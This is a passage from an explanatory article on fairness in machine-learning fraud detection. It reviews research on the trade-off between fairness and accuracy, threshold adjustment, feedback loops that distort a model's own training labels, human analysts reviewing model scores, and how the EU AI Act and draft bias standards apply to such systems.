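The loss in performance was even smaller on five data sets from the American Community Survey, a large census survey. In predicting who earned more than $50,000, with the same weight of 0.95, FairGBM raised fairness between men and women from 70.8% to 98.5%, while accuracy fell from 82.0% to 81.8%. A poor method can make the loss look much larger. One of the Fairlearn methods reached 98% fairness on the fraud data but caught only 24% of the fraud.

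Fairband adds no training time but loses some recall. FairGBM loses almost no recall but takes about twice as long to train as LightGBM, so neither tool offers both of Feedzai's selling points.

### Why some cost usually remains

A fairness constraint narrows the set of models a team can choose from. If a bank already had the best possible model for catching fraud and that model broke the constraint, the best model that met the constraint could not catch more fraud, and would normally catch less. A team can improve fairness and performance together only if its first model was not the best available. This happens often, since no search is exhaustive, but a team can't count on it indefinitely.

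The invented bank from the first section shows why a fairer model can catch fewer fraudsters. Its model wrongly flagged 3% of honest younger applicants and 9% of honest older ones, about 5% overall, and caught 70% of the fraudsters in each group. Suppose the bank brings both error rates to 5% by flagging more younger applicants and fewer older ones. It might then catch 74% of the younger fraudsters and 60% of the older ones, for a total of 134 out of 200 instead of 140. It catches six fewer because the older people it stops flagging were, on average, more likely to be fraudsters than the younger people it flags in their place. If the two sets of people had carried nearly the same risk, the bank would have caught almost as many fraudsters as before.

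Equality also does little here for honest applicants as a whole, because the bank would wrongly refuse 196 fewer older people but 198 more younger ones. The Fairband paper estimates that the fairer model would approve 411 more accounts a month for honest older applicants. But both models have about the same overall false positive rate, so the fairer one would presumably refuse a similar number of additional honest younger people.

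### Why the cost varies with the data

In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), again including Saleiro, examined the causes of disparities. They added an artificial protected attribute with two groups, A and B, to the real fraud data and controlled how it related to fraud. For each kind of bias, they made ten versions of the data, trained six types of model, and looked at the models with the highest recall.

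Making one group much smaller made the models' fairness unpredictable but did not make them unfair on average. When one group was 99% of the data, a model could be fair on one sample and very unfair on another. Giving group A a higher fraud rate than group B affected the models more consistently. They wrongly flagged more honest people in A and missed fewer of its fraudsters. Hiding the group attribute from the model and equalising the fraud rates in the training data each worked as a simple remedy.

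Neither remedy worked when the groups had equal fraud rates but fraud was harder to detect in A. The models then made more errors of both kinds about A, and hiding the attribute widened the gap in false positive rates. Random forests, which had been the fairest type of model in the other experiments, became the least fair. The models also treated A worse when the training data wrongly marked honest people in A as fraudsters, but they tended to treat both groups equally when A really did have more fraud and wrong labels hid the excess.

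Hiding the attribute worked in the second experiment, but that is probably weak evidence that hiding age would work. The researchers had linked the artificial attribute to the rest of the application only through fraud, so hiding it left the model with no other clues to a person's group, whereas a real application would contain some. In *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models*, Kamalaruban (2024) found that removing attributes such as gender did not reduce bias in models of payment fraud, probably because the remaining data contained clues to them, though the data were synthetic.

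A bank therefore can't tell from Feedzai's results how much accuracy it would lose by making its own model fairer. If the model is unfair because it has little useful information about one group, the bank may need better information, and reweighting its existing data will not help much.

### Changing the thresholds instead

A simpler approach is to leave the model unchanged and give each group its own threshold. Kit Rodolfa and Rayid Ghani, who had worked with Saleiro on Aequitas, tested this without him. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) covers four programmes with limited capacity: mental health outreach in Johnson County, housing inspections in San José, support for pupils at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and help for school-funding requests on DonorsChoose. Before any adjustment,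 recall in the better-served group was 50% higher than in the other group in Johnson County, and up to 250% higher in El Salvador.

The researchers lowered the threshold for the worse-served group and raised it for the other until recall was equal, keeping the total number of places the same. They chose the thresholds using data from one period and tested them on data from a later one. The disparities shrank substantially, and precision never changed by more than one percentage point. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant, but their small size is more persuasive.

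This is the best evidence for a negligible trade-off. It also exposes a weakness in Fairband's approach, because every unadjusted model in the first Johnson County experiment had a significant disparity, so choosing the fairest would not have been enough. Accuracy probably fell so little partly because places were scarce. When a programme can reach only a fraction of the people in need, many people just below the threshold are nearly as likely to need help as those just above it. The result may not hold for fraud detection, where the trait being predicted is rarer and the people the model selects are harmed.

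A more direct challenge came from André Cruz, who was lead author on both Fairband and FairGBM. Those papers had argued that adjusting thresholds after training could be far from optimal. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on six data sets, using 20 combinations of model and fairness method, including FairGBM. On each data set, they took the most accurate model and adjusted its threshold separately for each group. At every level of fairness, this matched or beat all the other models.

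Cruz and Hardt thought earlier comparisons had been biased against threshold adjustment in two ways. Researchers had usually required it to achieve exact equality between groups while letting other methods fall somewhat short, and they had often started from different underlying models. To correct for the second problem, Cruz and Hardt took each fairness-trained model and reset its thresholds for maximum accuracy, ignoring fairness. This step, which they called "unprocessing", shows how good the model's underlying scores are, so researchers can compare two methods on equal terms.

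The slack matters because they were testing equalized odds, which requires equal false positive rates and equal recall. If fraud is easier to detect in one group, the only way to match both rates exactly may be to make worse decisions about that group, for instance by deciding some of its cases at random. Allowing the rates to differ by a few points can avoid this. A bank that wants only predictive equality has an easier task, because it can use a separate threshold for each group to equalize false positive rates and let recall differ.

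Cruz and Hardt found that the way to make a model fairer with the least loss of accuracy is often to train the most accurate model possible and then adjust its thresholds. They did not find that this avoids all loss of accuracy. Fairness methods still had some value in their experiments, because on three of the five census tasks a model trained with one produced the most accurate scores. The general result makes sense in theory, because if a model's scores are close to the best possible estimates of risk, adjusting its thresholds is close to the best possible way to equalise error rates. There are exceptions in theory, but Cruz and Hardt found none in their data.

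However, they worked with census and medical survey data and mainly measured accuracy. Neither the Fairband paper nor the FairGBM paper compares its method with separate thresholds on the bank's data, the comparison a bank most needs. There is some evidence that thresholds can work for fraud. In *Multiple Attribute Fairness*, M Y, Ravindran and colleagues at Adobe (2022) set a separate threshold for each country in a commercial fraud detector and considerably reduced the differences in error rates. But they accepted any country within two standard deviations of the average, a test that five or fewer groups would pass whatever their error rates.

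Separate thresholds also require the bank to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. That is easy for age, but for ethnicity or religion the bank would have to ask every customer, as Cruz and colleagues pointed out when they proposed Fairband. Openly holding people of different ages to different standards may be harder to defend under discrimination law than using one model for everyone. Fairband and FairGBM need the protected attribute only while the bank builds and tests the model, which may be a better reason to use them than any advantage in accuracy.

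## What happens after deployment, and who is responsible under the EU AI Act?

Methods for making a model fairer rely on records of who turned out to be a fraudster. Once a bank uses the model, its decisions affect those records. The bank refuses the applicants the model flags, so it never learns which of them were honest. Fraudsters find out what gets through and change their behaviour, and the analysts who review doubtful cases make mistakes. A model that passed its audit before launch can therefore be unfair a few months later without the bank noticing.

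### How a model's decisions distort its data

Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, simulated this problem with real applications to open a bank account. They assumed that the bank, as is common in the industry, treats every flagged applicant as a fraudster in its records and trains the next model on those records. Fraudsters whom the model misses are recorded correctly once their fraud comes to light, but honest applicants whom it flags stay recorded as fraudsters because nothing corrects the mistake.

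The researchers trained the first model on three months of data, used the fourth month to set a threshold with a false positive rate of 5%, and tested the model on the fifth. They repeated this, moving forward a month at a time, until they had trained four models. In the simulation, the bank believed throughout that it was wrongly flagging 5% of honest applicants, but among older applicants the real rate rose from 8% with the first model to 30% with the last.

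A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 10,000 honest people apply each month and the first model flags 500 of them. The bank records the 500 as fraudsters, and the second model learns to flag applicants like them. The next month brings another 500 or so applicants of that kind, whom the bank again counts as fraudsters. It sets the new threshold so that the model flags 5% of the other 9,500, which is 475 people. The bank still calculates a false positive rate of 5%, but the model has flagged 975 honest people, or 9.75%. If f is the false positive rate of the first model, the real rate after n models is

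1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f at 8%, this gives about 28% after four models, close to the 30% in the simulation. The match may be partly luck, since the formula assumes that each model again flags everyone of the kind that earlier models flagged. The formula may also explain why the gap between groups grows. If younger applicants started at 4%, they would reach about 15%, and the gap would widen from 4 percentage points to 13. The ratio would hardly change, so an audit that reported only ratios would miss most of the harm.

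Pombal and colleagues set a separate threshold for each age group to equalise the false positive rates in the bank's records, but the real rates still tended to diverge as wrong labels accumulated. Dropping the oldest training data, which companies often do to save storage, brought the bank's estimate closer to the truth but widened the gap between the age groups.

The simulation is close to a worst case, because some banks have people check flagged applications before recording them as fraud. A bank could also accept a small random sample of flagged applicants and see what they do. In the previous section's example of 100,000 applicants, the model flagged 670 fraudsters and 4,950 honest people. Accepting 2% of them would open about 112 accounts, 13 of them for fraudsters. That sample would be large enough to show that most flags were wrong, but probably too small to compare small groups.

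Pombal and colleagues also simulated fraudsters who adapt. They split the applicants into two artificial groups of equal size and equal fraud rates, then added two pieces of information that made fraud easier to detect in one group. In the test months this information became useless, as if that group's fraudsters had learned to hide the signs. The best models then caught less fraud and became less fair. They did worse than models that never had the extra information, because they had relied on it and failed to learn other useful patterns. A team that picks a model by its past performance and fairness may therefore pick the wrong one.

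### Sharing decisions with human reviewers

Many fraud systems decide the clear cases automatically and leave the doubtful ones to analysts. An audit of the model then covers only part of the process, since an analyst may correct or add to the model's mistakes about one group.

Several of Saleiro's papers deal with how to divide cases between people and models. "Learning to defer" means training software to decide which cases to leave to a person, ideally those the person is more likely than the model to get right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022), which Saleiro co-wrote, gives two reasons why the usual methods fail in fraud detection. First, they judge reviewers against the correct answer, which is unknown for declined purchases. Second, they don't account for how many cases each person can handle, so they would send everything to the best analyst.

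In an invented example, Ana gets 5% of easy cases and 10% of hard cases wrong, while Rui gets 6% and 30% wrong. There are 100 cases of each kind, and each person can review 100. Ana is better at both kinds, but she should take the hard cases because the two would then make 16 mistakes in total, compared with 35 if they swapped.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a method. The method uses past cases, each reviewed by only one analyst, to estimate how likely each analyst is to make a mistake on a given case. It then looks for the way to assign cases that has the lowest total cost, given each analyst's workload and the different costs of missing fraud and refusing an honest customer. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average.

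Saleiro and his co-authors simulated 50 analysts with different biases and habits for *FiFAR* (2023), a public dataset, because real reviews are expensive to collect. Researchers can use the simulated analysts to test whether an assignment method works when reviewers are biased, but they are not evidence of how biased real analysts are. An assignment that minimises total cost can still be unfair. It could send most older customers to the analyst who makes the most mistakes about them, so a team needs to audit the final decisions as well as the model's scores.

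### Do explanations help reviewers?

Companies often show analysts an explanation of each score, hoping it will help them notice when the model is wrong. Jesus, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How can I choose an explainer?* with three professional fraud analysts at a large online retailer. The analysts reviewed 1,300 real purchases that the retailer's model had been uncertain about. In the first stage, they saw only the details of the purchase, such as the shipping address and the customer's history. In the second, they also saw the model's score. In the third, they saw the score with an explanation from one of three popular tools, LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which listed the six facts that most affected the score.

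The analysts were right 62% of the time with the details alone and 51% of the time with the score, when guessing would have given 50%. Adding explanations raised their accuracy to between 57% and 60%, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. The analysts worked fastest with the score or with TreeInterpreter. They also agreed with one another less often once they saw the score, although the researchers thought there were too few shared cases to be sure.

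Saleiro and several of the same researchers then ran a second experiment with the same analysts and reached a different conclusion from the first study, which had suggested that model scores make analysts worse. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) criticised the first study for using a sample in which half the purchases were fraudulent, compared with 15% of the purchases analysts really reviewed. They used the real rate, included 500 purchases for each condition, and let analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague, as they normally could. They also measured the share of possible revenue that the retailer would lose through mistakes.

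| What analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Time, first study | Accuracy, second study | Time, second study | Revenue lost, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 62% | 60 s | 77% | 79 s | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51% | 45 s | 82% | 51 s | 8.9% |
| Details, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 s | 81–83% | 58–67 s | 9.7–11.6% |

In the second study, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, mainly because they rejected fewer honest customers. Explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions. The researchers also tried fake explanations, including some that listed irrelevant facts such as the seconds in the time of purchase, and the analysts performed about as well with these as with real ones. They noticed that the fake explanations were poor and said the real ones made them more confident, so their confidence did not show whether an explanation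 helped.

The second study is the better guide to everyday work, but accuracy is still a poor measure. Because 85% of the purchases were legitimate, an analyst who approved everything would have been more accurate than the real analysts were in any condition. The differences in lost revenue between the score and the other conditions were too small to rule out chance. Both studies had only three analysts, who always saw the details first, the score second and the explanations last, so practice may have affected the results. Neither study compared mistakes across groups of customers, so they are evidence about whether explanations help analysts catch fraud but only indirect evidence about fairness.

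### Saleiro on regulation and responsibility

Saleiro has said less publicly about regulation than about technical methods. On 29 November 2023 he took part in a webinar on bias in financial AI with Brandon Purcell of the research firm Forrester and Jimmie Franklin of Vixio, a publisher of regulatory news. Feedzai's advertisement for the webinar, *How to Be Responsible with AI* (2023), praises the EU for recognising the problem, but this is company marketing and shouldn't count as Saleiro's opinion.

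He was more direct three years later, after leaving Feedzai. In Jornal de Negócios' *"Há uma tentativa de escusar de responsabilidades" as empresas de IA* (2026), an interview of 2 November, he said that AI companies are trying to excuse themselves from responsibility. According to the newspaper's summary, he thinks that large companies try to make the technology seem too complex for even the best minds to understand, that accidents will happen, and that there is always a human responsibility.

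This principle doesn't settle which human is responsible when a fraud system refuses an honest applicant. It could be someone at the company that built the model, someone at the bank that chose the threshold or the analyst who approved the refusal. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of the duties on companies and public bodies. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and sells or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. If a bank buys a fraud model from Feedzai, Feedzai is normally the provider and the bank is the deployer.

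### The exception for fraud detection

The Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or credit score, except those that detect financial fraud. A model that refuses loans for suspected fraud is therefore generally not high-risk, although one that refuses them because the applicant may not repay is. The list doesn't include opening a bank account. Most of Saleiro's research at Feedzai therefore concerns systems outside the Act's strictest rules.

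His work in Chicago is closer to the uses covered by Annex III, although the Act would not have applied to American projects. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who may receive essential benefits and services, and systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending, the task COMPAS became known for.

The case for the exception is that banks have a legal duty to fight financial crime, and that fraudsters could exploit detailed information about how a system works. But an honest person who can't open an account suffers the same harm whichever kind of model caused it. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, offers some protection. It restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and in many cases gives them a right to human review, but it does not require a bank to compare its error rates across age groups.

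The stricter rules also do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date.

### Bias, sensitive data and human oversight

From that date, a provider of a high-risk system such as a credit-scoring model must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm fundamental rights, and take suitable steps to prevent and reduce them. The Act calls for special attention where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as happens when a lender trains a new model on the decisions of the last one. Providers must also monitor their systems after launch. A bank must assess the effects on fundamental rights before it uses AI for credit scoring.

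Banks will have to produce evidence separate from their existing controls, particularly on bias testing, because existing financial rules mainly protect financial stability, whereas the Act protects people's rights. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* reports that, according to the European Banking Authority, the Act's requirements on human oversight and data governance make no allowance for those rules.

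Auditing for bias often requires information that companies normally avoid collecting. The GDPR gives special protection to data such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if no alternative, such as synthetic or anonymised data, was adequate. They had to restrict access to the data and delete it once they had corrected the bias. The 2026 amendments extended this permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission had also wanted to relax the requirement that using the data be strictly necessary, but the Parliament and the member states kept it.

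This change matters more for fraud detection than most of the Act does. A company can now use data on ethnicity to check a fraud model for bias, though the Act doesn't require it to. The change matters less for the age comparisons in Saleiro's fraud papers, because age is not one of the GDPR's specially protected categories.

The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, avoid relying on it too much, and overrule it. The deployer must assign this job to people with the necessary skills, training and authority. The experiments with fraud analysts suggest that it will be hard to show that oversight works. A company could give its staff scores and explanations and find that they felt more confident but made no better decisions. It would have to test the decisions themselves, as the second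 study did.

### Who decides what counts as fair?

None of these rules specifies which fairness metric a company should use. The legal scholars Peter Davis and Sebastian Schwemer point out that the Act mentions fairness in its preamble but does not require it (paper abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law*, 2026). The European Parliament had proposed a fairness principle, but the final text left it out. Davis and Schwemer expect any practical meaning of fairness to come from technical standards or from related duties such as non-discrimination.

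European standards bodies are drafting a standard on bias, prEN 18283, and opened it for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano (2026) describes the draft's requirements in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*. A provider would have to identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include age. The provider would then choose and justify a metric for each risk and, before running any tests, decide how large an error to tolerate. All of this would go into a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation.

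Much of this resembles the procedure Saleiro taught in 2019, including the advice to set goals before looking at results. The main weakness is that providers would have to test a system's data and outputs, while testing its real-world effects would only be recommended. In the simulation by Pombal and colleagues, the model's outputs seemed to meet the 5% limit when compared with the bank's records, but not when compared with the true outcomes.

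Napolitano mainly objects that companies will still choose the definition of fairness and will mostly check their own work. The people affected have no right to know in advance which metric a company chose or how much bias it accepted, because the bias profile stays between the provider and the authorities. Most high-risk systems need no outside audit before launch. Napolitano cites an investigation of Facebook by the campaign group Global Witness as an example of what outsiders can find. In France, the platform showed adverts for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and adverts for mechanics to women 6% of the time. The Dutch and French equality bodies later found this discriminatory, though Meta, Facebook's owner, rejected the French decision.

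The objection is stronger about secrecy than about letting companies choose their own metric. Fairness metrics conflict, and a law that imposed one on every system would be wrong for many of them. Somebody has to choose the metric, and the draft would at least make companies give reasons. But a company has an interest in choosing a metric on which it already does well. The invented bank from the first section, for example, could report only its false negative rates. An official might catch this, but a refused applicant would never see the bank's reasoning.

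Part of the same objection applies to Saleiro's advice to leave the choice to the organisation that will use the model. The advice is easier to defend when that organisation is a city government answerable to voters than when it is a bank. His call for public bodies to publish their audits before using a system goes further than the draft standard and would answer Napolitano's complaint about secrecy if it also applied to companies.

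### Groups that an audit may overlook

Publishing an audit doesn't help people the audit never treated as a group. Moritz and Kennedy (2025), in *Operationalizing Critical Data Approaches in Fraud Detection in Latin America*, interviewed 18 people in the industry about taking fraud detection products into Latin American markets. Developers had trained many of these systems mainly on data from richer countries. They found that standard approaches can systematically disadvantage people who leave few of the online traces that such systems use to recognise an honest customer.

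An audit by age, sex and race could miss this. Someone of any age who has rarely shopped or banked online may look suspicious, and poorer people are more likely to be in that position. The interviews don't show how often systems wrongly refuse such customers, and one of the two authors works at Mastercard, which gives her inside knowledge of the industry but also a stake in it. A bank could measure the problem fairly easily by comparing false positive rates between applicants with long and short digital histories. The draft European standard might prompt some companies to do this, because the Charter's list of grounds also includes property and social origin. They would first have to recognise that a short digital history can be a sign of either.
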